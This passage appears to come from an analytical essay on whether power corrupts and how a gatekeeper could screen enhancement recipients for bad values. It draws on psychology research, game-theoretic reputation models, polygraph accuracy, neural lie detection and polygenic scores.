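*Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) proposed the theory behind much of this research. It defines power as the ability to affect others by punishing them or by giving or withholding resources. Keltner and colleagues argue that powerful people have more rewards within reach and fewer constraints, so they look for opportunities, feel good and act on impulse, while people with little power look out for threats and hold back. The theory is mainly about restraint, and a person who loses restraint might become more generous or more greedy.

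The largest test of the theory is a meta-analysis by Tyler Sabey and colleagues, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), which combined results from 269,534 people. It supported the theory and found that power affects behaviour more through emotion than through thought. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Sabey compares power to caffeine because he thinks power strengthens whatever is already in a person. He links power to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. The caffeine comparison goes further than the hypotheses tested in the meta-analysis, which were about attention, thinking, emotion and restraint, and did not compare how power affects people of good and bad character.

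Wei and Jiao (2024), in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, pooled 261 results. Power correlated at 0.19 with competitive, dishonest, aggressive or self-serving behaviour, accounting for less than 4 per cent of the variation between people. The correlation with speaking up, innovating and similar behaviour was about the same, at 0.21. Powerful people were slightly less likely to help others, but this result could be due to chance, and it conflicts with Sabey's account.

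People's sense of their own power also mattered much more than the position they held. It accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in bold behaviour that power could explain, and position accounted for the other 11 per cent. Some of this gap may arise because people often report their feelings and behaviour in the same questionnaire.

The evidence from real workplaces is weaker. DeCelles and colleagues also surveyed 173 working adults. Smithsonian Magazine reports that assertive people were more likely than passive ones to say they had cheated their employer in the past week if they had a weak moral identity, but less likely if they had a strong one. The survey relied on people to admit cheating, and the researchers had not assigned them their assertiveness or their jobs, so other differences between them could explain the result. A better study would follow people from before a promotion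 and compare them with equally keen candidates who narrowly missed it.

### Dark traits among leaders

Much of the case that bad people seek power comes from psychological research on "dark traits", which include Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that Hitler, Stalin, Mao and many other dictators clearly had such traits. They add that people with dark traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, partly because Machiavellians and narcissists tend to want power more than other people.

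Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that some of this evidence is weak. It is hard to assess the personality of someone long dead, and historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm than in those who did good. Political instability or extreme ideologies may explain more of the harm than personality does. They call the evidence that connects malevolent leaders with broader dangers, such as war and corruption, "fairly weak". For corruption they cite the Swiss experiments, in which Bendahan and colleagues measured honesty but not narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy. People with these traits tend to score low on honesty, so the experiments support the claim indirectly.

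Power might make people narcissistic, so even a reliable survey that found many narcissists among chief executives would not show that narcissists are more likely to reach the top. Mead et al. (2018) tested this possibility with 206 people. The researchers told everyone that they had achieved the best score for leadership, then told half that they would be the boss of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards, and the other half that they would share control equally (University of Melbourne, *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*). They concluded that power increases narcissism. If they are right, an assessor who measures a leader's personality after several years in office cannot assume that it was the same at appointment.

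Researchers disagree about whether bad people are more likely to gain power. According to Dorf on Law's *Avoiding the Perils of Power* (2016), Keltner finds that megalomaniacs and sociopaths are less likely to gain it than decent people, because others prefer to give power to someone who will use it for the common good. He thinks decent people become more selfish once they have it. Bad people could be more likely to gain power in some settings and less likely in others. Colleagues who have worked with a bully for years can refuse to promote him, but they don't get that chance if he seizes power or impresses a committee of strangers. A gatekeeper who chooses enhancement recipients from written applications is in a position more like the committee's.

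### Power without an office

A chief inspector has an official post, written duties and usually an end date. A recipient may have none of these, because her advantage is in her head or in an AI model she uses. She can still have power as Keltner and colleagues define it, since they distinguish power from formal authority. But intelligence alone does not give her power. A brilliant mathematician who works alone controls nobody, and gains power only when, for example, she makes a fortune or a minister comes to depend on her advice. This may happen gradually, so there may be no obvious moment when she gained power, which makes it hard to compare her behaviour before and after.

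It would also be harder to say when she was abusing her position. The Swiss students agreed beforehand on how a responsible leader should behave, but people haven't agreed on how a private citizen should use a mind far better than anyone else's. Her advantage might also be permanent. The first Swiss experiment took about 15 minutes, so it provides little evidence about what several decades of power would do to someone.

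If feeling powerful matters more than holding a position, a recipient who knows she is cleverer than the people around her might change before she controls anything. How others regard her might also matter. In *Differentiating the effects of power and status on unethical behavior*, Zhang and Wei (2024) found across 132 samples that people with more power behaved less ethically, while people with more status, meaning the respect others give them, behaved more ethically. A recipient whom the public admires would have both power and status, but someone who secretly used a powerful AI model would have only the power.

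Asking recipients about their attitude to power is unlikely to reveal much. *Power shapes power construal* reports three studies in which people in a powerful condition tended to describe power as a way of serving others. The researchers call this a "prosocial gloss" and attribute it to a greater sense of entitlement. A recipient who had begun to feel entitled to rule might sincerely describe herself as a public servant.

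## Why good behaviour is weak evidence of good values

People behave well for different reasons, and some of those reasons would disappear if nobody could punish bad behaviour. So if a gatekeeper cannot rely on what recipients say about themselves, watching what they do instead gives only weak evidence of their values.

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia, who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible whenever he turns its setting towards his palm. Nothing in the story suggests that he had behaved badly before. Once he is sure the ring works, he gets himself chosen as a messenger to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

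Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man, and claims that both men would steal and kill. He is playing devil's advocate, and 1000-Word Philosophy's *Why be Moral?* (2022) explains that Plato himself thinks people should do right even with the ring. But even if Glaucon is wrong about the just man, the two men may act alike while they risk punishment, so only what they do when nobody can punish them shows what they want.

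Rewards cause the same difficulty. If a man seems just, people will honour him, and then nobody can tell whether he loves justice or the honours. Glaucon concludes that, to prove himself, a truly just man would have to live until his death with a reputation as the worst of men. No gatekeeper could run that test, and candidates for enhancement would be in the opposite position, because a good reputation could earn them the enhancement.

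### When it pays to imitate

A simple model makes the problem more precise. Suppose there are two types of recipient. Good ones never abuse their position, and bad ones do so whenever they expect to gain by it. A bad recipient has a small opportunity now, worth b to her, but if she takes it she will lose her position. If she waits, she may get a much larger opportunity later, worth B. Today she values that at only dB, where d is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower if she is impatient or doubts that the opportunity will ever come. She will imitate a good recipient whenever

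dB > b.

For example, she could embezzle £10,000 now, or wait in the hope of running a fund from which she could take £10 million. Even if she thinks she has only a 1 in 10 chance of running the fund, waiting is worth an expected £1 million to her, so she keeps honest accounts.

If every bad recipient reasons like this, all recipients have clean records. Let g be the share who are good. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone with a clean record is good is

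g × 1 / (g × 1 + (1 − g) × 1) = g,

which is what the gatekeeper believed before anyone started watching.

The economist Ben Olken, in *Selection, Moral Hazard, and Voting*, reaches the same result for politicians who want to win re-election, and adds a third type, who misbehave whatever the consequences. Suppose 50 per cent of politicians are good, 40 per cent are opportunists who imitate them and 10 per cent always misbehave. A reliably clean record rules out the last group but doesn't distinguish good politicians from opportunists, so the probability that the politician is good rises from 50 per cent to 50/90, or about 56 per cent.

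The argument so far assumes that the small abuse is always discovered. If the chance of discovery is only q, a recipient who takes b now may still get B later, so she will hold back only if q × dB > b. The embezzler would therefore steal the £10,000 if she thought the chance of discovery was below 1 per cent. Gyges's ring reduces that chance to zero. Honest bookkeeping is therefore stronger evidence of good values when the treasurer knows that nobody will check her books.

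### Intelligence and the size of the prize

Greater intelligence makes imitation more attractive. A more capable person can do more with a large opportunity, which raises B, and is better at planning her way to it, which raises d. The more intelligent students in the experiments by Proto and colleagues already showed some of this patience.

She might also find ways to take small gains unnoticed, which lowers q. She then has no need to hold back, but the gatekeeper still sees a clean record.

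A recipient with bad values also has more to gain by behaving well and waiting when their work is more important. Someone who helps to design a very powerful AI might one day be able to control it, and would have reason to refuse almost any smaller temptation to keep that chance, while an adviser to a town library has little to wait for. So a clean record is weakest as evidence in the jobs where bad values would do the most harm.

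A recipient with bad values who imitates good ones does her job honestly while she waits for a large enough opportunity to abuse her abilities. If none comes, she may work honestly until she retires. A gatekeeper can therefore have good reason to reward good conduct, even though it is weak evidence of good values.

### What repeated observation reveals

A recipient with bad values might hide them for a long time. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied how long a pretence can last. In their model, a firm with a monopoly faces one possible competitor after another. An ordinary firm loses money by fighting a competitor and would rather share the market, but the competitors think there is a small chance that this firm gains from fighting. An ordinary firm therefore has a reason to fight early challengers, so that later ones stay away.

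In one example, the competitors put the chance that the firm is tough at 10 per cent, and each would gain as much from entering unopposed as it would lose in a fight. While at least five competitors remain, an ordinary firm would certainly fight any that entered. No competitor enters until three are left, and then, by Kreps and Wilson's formula, an ordinary firm gives in two times out of three. These numbers are the same whether the firm began with ten competitors or a thousand. If a competitor did enter while at least five remained and the firm fought, the others would still put the chance that it was tough at 10 per cent, because an ordinary firm would have fought too. For a recipient, the last few rounds could correspond to approaching retirement, or to an opportunity so large that she no longer needs a reputation.

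Only a few people need to have good values to make it worthwhile for others to pretend that they do. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (1993) describes a related model of cooperation. In it, a few players can only play tit-for-tat, which means they cooperate at first and then copy their partner's last move, and many other players pretend to be like them.

Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, contrasts selecting good politicians with punishing poor performance. These aims can conflict, because if a penalty is severe enough to make everyone behave well, voters can't tell who would have behaved well without it.

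Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, prove a version of this. In their model, voters see an imperfect signal of whether a politician worked or shirked, and then either keep him or replace him with someone new. Good politicians always work, while opportunists like being in office but dislike effort. If the incentives are strong enough, one possible outcome is that every politician always works and the voters never learn who is good. When voters see only a good or a bad result, this can happen if

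δ ≥ κ / (p − (1 − p)(1 − κ)),

where δ is how much a politician values the next period compared with this one, κ is the cost of effort as a share of the benefit of office, and p is the probability that the signal is right. If effort costs half the benefit of office and the signal is right 90 per cent of the time, δ has to be at least 0.59.

If δ is lower than that, opportunists sometimes shirk. Voters eventually replace every opportunist they elect, until they find a good politician, whom they keep for ever. (Strong incentives don't guarantee good results either, since they also allow outcomes in which some politicians shirk indefinitely.) This suggests that a gatekeeper would learn more from a trial period with light supervision and small stakes than from one in which any misstep would end a candidate's career.

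But the voters in this model can survive any number of bad terms and can always remove the incumbent. A recipient's first serious abuse might put her beyond anyone's control, and a gatekeeper who dismissed her from a job could not take back edited genes. Finding out who is bad could also take longer than a human career, even though a 2004 result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, cited by Kartik and colleagues, shows that observers with imperfect signals eventually learn the type of someone they cannot replace.

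Banks and Sundaram (1998), in *Optimal Retention in Agency Problems*, also find that selection partly works. In their model, an employer can influence workers only by deciding whether to keep them. The workers the employer keeps are more productive on average than untried ones, but each becomes less productive over time. By analogy, a gatekeeper might reasonably prefer someone with a long clean record to someone untried, but should not assume that person will keep behaving as well.

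There is evidence that some politicians behave well only while they have something to gain. In Brazil, where mayors face a two-term limit, the central government audited randomly chosen municipalities. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2009) used the results to compare mayors who could stand again with those who could not. Mayors who could be re-elected misappropriated 27 per cent fewer resources. Second-term mayors had had longer to learn how to steal, which might explain part of the difference, but voters had already re-elected them once, which should have removed some of the worst. Olken points to a fairer comparison, between second-term mayors and those first-term mayors who went on to win again. The prospect of re-election was far from enough to make every dishonest mayor behave, since mayors who had it still took nearly three-quarters as much as the others.

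### If imitators sometimes slip

Real people make mistakes, so a clean record should be worth something. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose 1 per cent of recipients are bad, and each of them has a chance s of a detectable slip in any year. Good recipients never appear to slip. After n clean years, the probability that a recipient is bad is

0.01 × (1 − s)ⁿ / (0.01 × (1 − s)ⁿ + 0.99).

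| Chance of a detectable slip per year | After 10 clean years | After 20 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 0.95% | 0.91% | 0.82% |
| 5% | 0.60% | 0.36% | 0.13% |

Of 1,000 recipients, ten would have bad values at the start. If each of them had a 5 per cent chance of slipping each year, the gatekeeper would expect to catch four in ten years and miss six. If the chance were 0.5 per cent, nine or ten would remain undetected. Reducing the probability that a recipient with a clean record has bad values to one in a thousand would take about 45 years without a slip in the first case and about 460 in the second.

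These figures assume that the chance of a slip stays the same. A recipient who learns from her near misses would slip less often over time, so the later years of her record would be weaker evidence than the early ones. The gatekeeper also has to guess s, because it can't work out s from the imitators it has caught without knowing how many it has missed.

### What could tell the types apart

A gatekeeper needs evidence that is easier for good candidates to produce than for bad ones. One option is a costly signal, something a good candidate would be willing to do and a bad one would not. The gatekeeper could require candidates to give away most of their money, for example, or spend ten years nursing the poor. But a bad candidate will pay up to dB for the position. That is £1 million in the embezzlement example, and it would be £100 million if the fund were a hundred times larger. A price high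 enough to deter bad candidates would also exclude good people who are not rich or who have children to support.

A better test is to ask for a commitment that would make a bad candidate give up more than a good one. For example, a recipient could agree never to hold public office or profit from her enhanced abilities. Someone who wants to cure malaria would give up little by agreeing, while someone who wants to rule would give up most of what she wanted from the enhancement. However, the test's value depends on how well the agreement can be enforced, because a candidate who expects to be clever enough to escape it later will sign without hesitation.

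The gatekeeper can try to recreate the ring with a concealed test. She arranges an opportunity to steal or cheat, makes it look as if nobody could find out, and secretly watches. But an imitator with a lot to lose will be suspicious. The embezzler would take £10,000 only if she thought the chance of discovery was below 1 per cent, or below 0.01 per cent with the larger fund. Gyges tried his ring several times before he relied on it, and a careful recipient would also look for signs of a trap. If recipients know that the gatekeeper uses such tests, they may treat every temptation as one. This would improve their behaviour, but the gatekeeper would learn less from it. And someone who leaves £10,000 alone, even when certain that nobody is watching, might still take £10 million.

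A person's behaviour before anyone had heard of an enhancement programme cannot have been an attempt to get into it. Someone who was generous at fifteen may still have wanted to impress her teachers or get into a good university. Such early evidence is also likely to concern small stakes, and it will be out of date if her values have changed since. Once a programme is well known, ambitious families will start preparing their children for it early. Early behaviour is therefore most useful as evidence about the first recipients, and it is unavailable when the recipient is an embryo.

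The most direct solution would be to examine the brain itself, for example with a scan that showed what someone wanted regardless of what she said or did. An assessor would have to understand how the brain stores goals, and nobody has yet worked out how it stores even ordinary beliefs. Researchers would also have to develop the method on people without the enhancement, and it might fail on a brain that enhancement had altered. Even an accurate scan would show only what the recipient wanted at the time of the scan.

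Emulation might be an exception. Operators could put a copy of the person in a simulation where it believed it had the ring, and see what it did. But the copy might guess that it was in a simulation, and its values might differ from the original person's.

### People who are neither type

One objection is that most people have mixed motives, and what they do repeatedly may change what they want. On this view, which goes back to Aristotle, people become honest by acting honestly. A young official might refuse bribes at first because she is afraid of prison. After twenty years, she may find the idea of taking one disgusting. If so, her long record of good conduct is evidence about her character and has also helped to form it.

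This is plausible, and it weakens the two-type model. Few people could plan a betrayal for decades while living among colleagues who trust them, and some who tried would probably come to care about those colleagues. But how reassuring this is depends on how many people change, and in which direction. Suppose half of the bad recipients in the illustration became sincerely good over ten years. The share of bad recipients would fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent. If 1 per cent of the good recipients also went bad over the same period, the share would instead rise to about 1.5 per cent, because good recipients far outnumbered bad ones at the start.

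What the person has been practising also matters. An official who is honest because she expects an audit might become honest by habit, or just very good at judging when audits are likely. Her record would look the same either way. The recipients with the largest plans also have the most reason to keep reminding themselves that they are pretending, which could stop honesty from becoming a habit.

People with mixed motives create another difficulty, because they may behave well only until the temptation is large enough. An official who has turned down £10,000 that she could safely have taken has shown that she can resist that amount, but not what she would do for £10 million. In the Swiss experiments by Bendahan and colleagues, leaders were more likely to make a selfish choice when they could take more. A recipient of strong enhancement might face far larger temptations than any she had met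 before, so twenty years of refusing ordinary bribes would be weak evidence of how she would respond.

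## Tests for choosing trustworthy recipients

A gatekeeper has to choose someone without being able to see how candidates would act if they could never be caught. Employers and intelligence agencies face a similar problem on a smaller scale, and they rely on questionnaires, references, background investigations and lie detectors. Researchers are also trying to detect deception from brain activity and to predict personality from DNA. Some of these methods do much better than chance under good conditions, but the candidates a gatekeeper most needs to reject are also likely to be the best at beating them.

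### Questionnaires, references and background checks

In personality questionnaires, people rate how well various statements describe them. Integrity tests, which some employers give to job applicants, contain questions about honesty, such as whether the applicant has ever taken anything from work. An applicant can usually guess which answer the employer wants. Althaus and Baumann point out that most measures of dark traits are questionnaires or interviews, which a clever person can pass by lying. In a few performance tests, it isn't obvious which trait is being measured, but from a brief look at the research, Althaus and Baumann think these tests have low validity.

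The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a widely used measure of psychopathy, has 20 items, some about cruelty, manipulation and lack of guilt, and others about impulsiveness, sudden anger and unrealistic goals. Someone who is cruel and impulsive therefore scores higher than someone equally cruel but patient. Althaus and Baumann think the patient person is probably more dangerous, so a gatekeeper who relied on the total score could reject the impulsive person and accept the patient one.

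A gatekeeper can also ask people who know the candidate. *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) reports that ratings by friends and family tend to resemble people's ratings of themselves. This suggests that research volunteers are fairly honest, but unlike candidates, they have little to gain by lying. Former colleagues may reveal things that a candidate would leave out, unless the candidate has charmed, bribed or frightened them. Althaus and Baumann consider such reports harder to manipulate than questionnaires, but not a complete solution.

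Background investigators look for evidence of what the candidate has done. Before someone receives a top-secret security clearance, investigators interview former spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbours, and review medical and psychiatric records. They may find debts, a false CV or a history of bullying, but they will find nothing if the candidate has spent years imitating a good person.

Even experienced, well-informed politicians misjudge people. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. Winston Churchill later said that Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Althaus and Baumann give these examples, though they note that leaders may say such things for political reasons.

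### The polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The examiner uses changes in these responses to judge whether the person is lying. People who fear exposure tend to react more strongly, but so do honest people who are nervous about the test.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies, all of which concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. In the laboratory data, the median accuracy index was 0.86. This index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth-teller, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. People without equipment do little better than guessing, detecting lies about 54 per cent of the time, according to *Influence of Stimulus Layout and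 Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements* (2026).

The National Research Council thought the polygraph's real accuracy was almost certainly lower than these studies suggest, especially in screening. Someone asked whether they took a file home yesterday knows what the question means, but someone asked whether they have ever revealed secrets to an unauthorised person may not be sure what counts. Employers who screen applicants also have to predict future behaviour from past behaviour of a different kind, such as whether someone who lied about taking drugs is more likely to become a spy. Asking candidates for enhancement whether they would abuse their new abilities would be even vaguer, because they might honestly not know what they would do with abilities that nobody has ever had.

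People can also deliberately alter every response that a polygraph measures. This apparently lets liars pass in some laboratory conditions, though nobody knows whether it would fool an examiner trained to look for it. The Council worried most about serious spies, who have strong reasons to learn these techniques and the resources to do so. Truthful members of stigmatised groups may also react as examiners expect liars to, which would put them at a disadvantage.

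### The cost of a false alarm

Even a fairly accurate test works badly when the people it is meant to detect are rare. The Council imagined a group of 10,000 employees that includes 10 spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the Council expected from a polygraph. The examiner has to decide how suspicious a result must be for an employee to fail.

| Threshold | Spies caught | Spies missed | Honest employees who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
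|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | about 1 in 200 |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | about 1 in 20 |

At the sensitive threshold, the test catches 80 per cent of the spies and fails 16 per cent of the honest employees. There are 999 honest employees for every spy, so nearly everyone who fails is honest:

8 / (8 + 1,598) ≈ 0.005.

A stricter threshold spares most of these people but misses eight of the ten spies. It still classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but passing everybody would classify 99.9 per cent correctly.

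The Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for the US Department of Energy to rely on when screening employees. The department later reduced its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. In private companies, wrongly failed tests had already hurt an estimated 400,000 workers a year before Congress restricted the tests' use, according to Senate testimony cited in Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002).

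The Council's conclusion depends partly on how harmful it is to suspect honest people. An agency cannot easily do without 1,600 of its staff, but a gatekeeper with many more candidates than places can turn good people away and still fill every place. Suppose 100 people apply for ten places and five of them have bad values. The gatekeeper gives everyone the same imaginary test and picks ten at random from those who pass.

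| Threshold | Bad candidates left, on average | Good candidates left, on average | Chance that at least one of the ten recipients is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 5 | 95 | 42% |
| Strict | 4 | 95 | 35% |
| Sensitive | 1 | 80 | 12% |

The sensitive threshold is clearly better here. The gatekeeper loses about 15 good candidates, but 80 remain for ten places. It would be much less attractive if only a dozen people in the world had the skills the programme needed. A 12 per cent chance of enhancing someone with bad values is still high if that person could do enormous damage.

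The gatekeeper could add a second test. The Council saw good theoretical reasons for combining methods, but found no serious research on doing so. If the two tests in this example were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, requiring candidates to pass both would reduce the risk from 12 to about 3 per cent. But if anyone who could fool one test could also fool the other, the second test would remove only good candidates, and the risk would rise to about 14 per cent. The gatekeeper should therefore combine methods that candidates would have to beat in different ways, such as a background check and a polygraph, rather than two kinds of questionnaire.

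These calculations assume that every bad candidate has the same chance of passing. In practice, the few bad candidates who pass would probably be the calmest and best prepared, so they could also be the most dangerous.

The polygraph can be useful even when it is inaccurate. The Council thought it probably deters some people from applying and leads others to confess. These effects depend on people believing the test works, and a well-informed candidate for enhancement may not believe it.

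### Looking for lies in the brain

Brain-based methods share the polygraph's main weakness. According to *Psychobiological Correlates of Instructed Deceptive Responding* (2026), researchers cannot directly identify any physiological sign specific to lying, so they have to rely on signs of broader processes, such as stress or mental effort, which also occur in people who are telling the truth.

In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) scanned people who had a reason to deceive others in a game, and trained a program to predict deception from the scans. The program could also predict what people did in a control task that involved no deception, which means that much of its apparent success had nothing to do with lying. The researchers then trained it to predict deception while doing no better than chance on the control task, which made it a more valid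 measure. However, this method can remove only the confounding signals that are also present in the control task.

Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, is cheaper and more portable than a scanner. Nicolescu, Adochiei and colleagues (2026), in *Deception Detection from Five-Channel Wearable EEG on LieWaves*, used recordings from 27 people who wore a simple headset while telling the truth in one session and lying on instruction in another. One program classified 99.94 per cent of short segments correctly, but its training data included other recordings of the same people, and the researchers warn that this figure means little in practice. Another program classified 66.7 per cent of sessions correctly when tested on people whose recordings were not in its training data. Its accuracy index was 0.58, far below the polygraph's 0.86 in the laboratory.

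Other researchers test for hidden knowledge rather than lies. In a concealed information test, the examiner shows a suspect several items, such as pieces of jewellery, and looks for signs that the suspect recognises the one from the crime. *Decoding concealed information using multimodal neurophysiological signals* reports that a program using brain and body signals could tell with 94.2 per cent accuracy whether people were concealing knowledge of an object, a person or a place. Only ten people took part, and people can use mental tricks to defeat some versions of the test that use brain scans. A gatekeeper might use the test to find out whether a candidate recognises a foreign agent she claims never to have met. The test would not reveal her values, because there is no picture that only people with bad values would recognise.

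*Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies* (Kim and Kim, 2021) comes closer to what a gatekeeper needs. The researchers studied lies that benefited both the liar and someone else, which look the same from outside whether the motive is selfish or generous. They compared each person's brain activity during these lies with activity during clearly selfish and clearly altruistic ones, and took a closer resemblance to the selfish lies as a sign of a selfish motive. People whose activity in one region was more like that seen during selfish lies also lied faster. This fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it, because there is no independent way to check a person's true motive.

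Even if the method works, it measures a motive behind a small decision in a laboratory. Most mind-decoding research has more modest aims. *The role of fMRI in the mind decoding process in adults* (2025) gives one aim as reading cognitive states, intentions or mental images from brain activity. This would reveal only what was in a candidate's mind at the time.

### Measures that nobody can manipulate

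Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop "manipulation-proof" measures of malevolence, by which they mean strongly elevated dark traits. Doctors usually diagnose a personality disorder only when someone has severe problems or has to see a therapist, perhaps after committing a crime, so a cruel person with good self-control may never be diagnosed. The most dangerous people would also understand the importance of hiding what they are like, and many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless.

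Althaus and Baumann think brain measures might be particularly hard to fake. A scan might show, for example, that someone feels pleasure or no distress when watching another person in pain. Researchers would need examples of malevolent people to train such a test. The obvious volunteers are diagnosed psychopaths, many of whom are in prison. They may differ from malevolent people who have avoided detection, so a test that worked well on prisoners could miss a successful manipulator.

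If researchers solved this problem, a trusted test could inform the public as well as the gatekeeper. Many people suspected that Hitler and Stalin were malevolent, but anyone who said so could be dismissed as a slanderer or punished. A public test result would make it easier for people to act together, because everyone would have the same evidence and know that others had it too.

Althaus and Baumann also describe how people could misuse such tests. A government might falsely label its opponents psychopaths. Even an honestly run test would make mistakes, and it might discriminate against people for traits they cannot change, regardless of what they had done. If the test succeeded, employers might also start using personality tests for ordinary jobs. Althaus and Baumann still think the tests would be worthwhile for very influential positions, where people already accept intrusive vetting.

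They particularly want to screen the first people whose brains are copied into computers. Those copies could have great influence over a society in which many minds run as software, and one malevolent person might become the basis for many of those minds. But good screening would not guarantee good values later, because competition between copies might favour the more ruthless ones.

### Genetic selection for character

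Questionnaires and polygraphs can't be used on embryos, so a gatekeeper would have to rely on genes. Althaus and Baumann do not advocate genetic enhancement, but argue that anyone who uses it to create highly intelligent people should select against psychopathic and sadistic tendencies. Highly intelligent people would probably be overrepresented in influential positions, and one extremely intelligent sadist could do enough harm to outweigh any plausible benefit of the programme. Althaus and Baumann mainly want to prevent extreme cases, for instance by rejecting embryos whose genetic scores for dark traits are above the 99th percentile.

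Twin and family studies attribute about 30 to 60 per cent of the variation in personality to genes, but a parent choosing an embryo for its likely personality needs to know which variants matter, and each one has a tiny effect. In *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study*, Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues (2025) combined data on between 611,000 and 1.14 million people for each of five broad traits. The resulting genetic scores explained about 3.6 per cent of the variation in extraversion but only 1.0 per cent in agreeableness, which includes compassion and respect for others. The scores worked about as well within families, which matters for choosing between sibling embryos, but less well for people with African-like genomes.

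More data would improve the scores, but only up to a point. The version published in *Nature*, *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026), estimates that common variants explain between 4.8 and 9.3 per cent of the variation in measurements of each trait. Scores based on common variants cannot explain much more than that, although adding rarer variants might improve them. The journal's press release, *Genetic variants associated with human personality* (Nature Asia, 2026), stresses that the results do not suggest DNA can directly predict personality.

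Scores for intelligence are much better. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, a preprint from Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection, claims to explain 16.4 per cent of the variation. That is somewhat higher than the 12 per cent behind the earlier estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos gains 5.7 IQ points, or 0.38 SD. A score that explains 1 per cent of the variation has a correlation of 0.1 with the trait, so the same calculation for agreeableness gives

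1.54 × 0.7 × 0.1 ≈ 0.11 SD.

Few parents would notice such a small difference. They would also have to compromise, because the embryo with the best score for agreeableness is usually not the one with the best score for intelligence.

Genetic research on dark traits is at an earlier stage. *The Genetic Architecture of Self-Reported Psychopathy in Adults* (Tubbs, Mallard and colleagues, 2026) studied up to 10,558 people and estimated that common variants explain 12 to 14 per cent of the variation in psychopathy scores, but could not identify any single variant with confidence. The genetic correlation between psychopathy and antisocial behaviour was only moderate (0.54), so a genetic score designed to predict who gets into trouble could miss people who are callous but careful. *Using twin-pairs to assess potential bias in polygenic prediction of externalising behaviours* (2025) tested such a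 score on children. An earlier version of the paper reports that the score explained on average 0.4 per cent of the variation in callous and unemotional traits.

Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.1 with a dark trait, which is stronger than the correlation found for callous children, and both are normally distributed. Althaus and Baumann's cut-off, which rejects the 1 per cent of embryos with the highest scores, would then prevent only about 2 per cent of the cases in which someone ends up among the worst 1 per cent for the trait. Even with a score that captured everything Tubbs and colleagues attribute to common variants, the cut-off would prevent only about 7 per cent.

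Repeated selection over several laboratory generations could have a larger effect. If it moved a score for agreeableness by 10 SD, the trait itself might move by about 1 SD, though this extrapolation is as doubtful as the one for intelligence. Althaus and Baumann warn that a change of more than 1 or 2 SD could be harmful, because very trusting people are easy to exploit. They also fear that a dictatorship might call rebelliousness antisocial and select against it.

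Tubbs and colleagues found that the genetic influences on psychopathy tended to go with worse cognitive functioning, so selecting for intelligence might slightly reduce psychopathy as well. But the participants described themselves, and more intelligent psychopaths may simply be better at hiding it.

### Applying the tests to recipients

Adult candidates are still ordinary people when a gatekeeper first screens them, so methods that work on ordinary people should work about as well on them. It is difficult to predict what they will do after enhancement. The National Research Council notes that a test can be accurate for some people or situations and not for others. To check whether a test predicts abuse by recipients, researchers would have to enhance people, including some who failed it, and see who abused their advantage. That could take decades, and nobody should run the experiment with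 strong enhancement.

A gatekeeper might also want to test people who are already enhanced, perhaps before giving them more authority. Lie detection would probably be less reliable for them. *Inhibition and cognitive workload during deception about planned behavior* (2026) explains that liars have to suppress the truth and keep two versions of events in mind, which tends to make them slower and less accurate. Brain signals may show some of this effort before the person speaks, according to Setionago's news report *Brain signals can reveal when a person is preparing* (2026). But someone with a much better working memory might find lying almost effortless. Nicolescu and colleagues' program was already unreliable when tested on new people, and an enhanced brain could differ from the training examples far more than those people's brains did.

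Candidates can get some of this advantage before enhancement. A capable AI model could help a candidate rehearse for an interview or work out which answers would score well on a questionnaire. The gatekeeper would then be testing the candidate and the model together, and the test might be less accurate than past research on unaided people suggests.

### People who are sincere and dangerous

Althaus and Baumann focus on personality rather than ideology partly because tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for political stability. They also cite studies in which people with dark traits were more likely to support political violence. But someone can hold extreme beliefs without being cruel, vain or manipulative.

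Suppose a candidate believes that everyone will suffer for eternity unless the whole world adopts her religion. She is honest with her friends and gives most of her salary to the poor. She might well come out as the best candidate on these tests. She would get low scores for dark traits, and her neighbours would praise her. If a polygraph examiner asked whether she wanted to harm anyone, she could truthfully say no, because she thinks forcing people to convert would save them.

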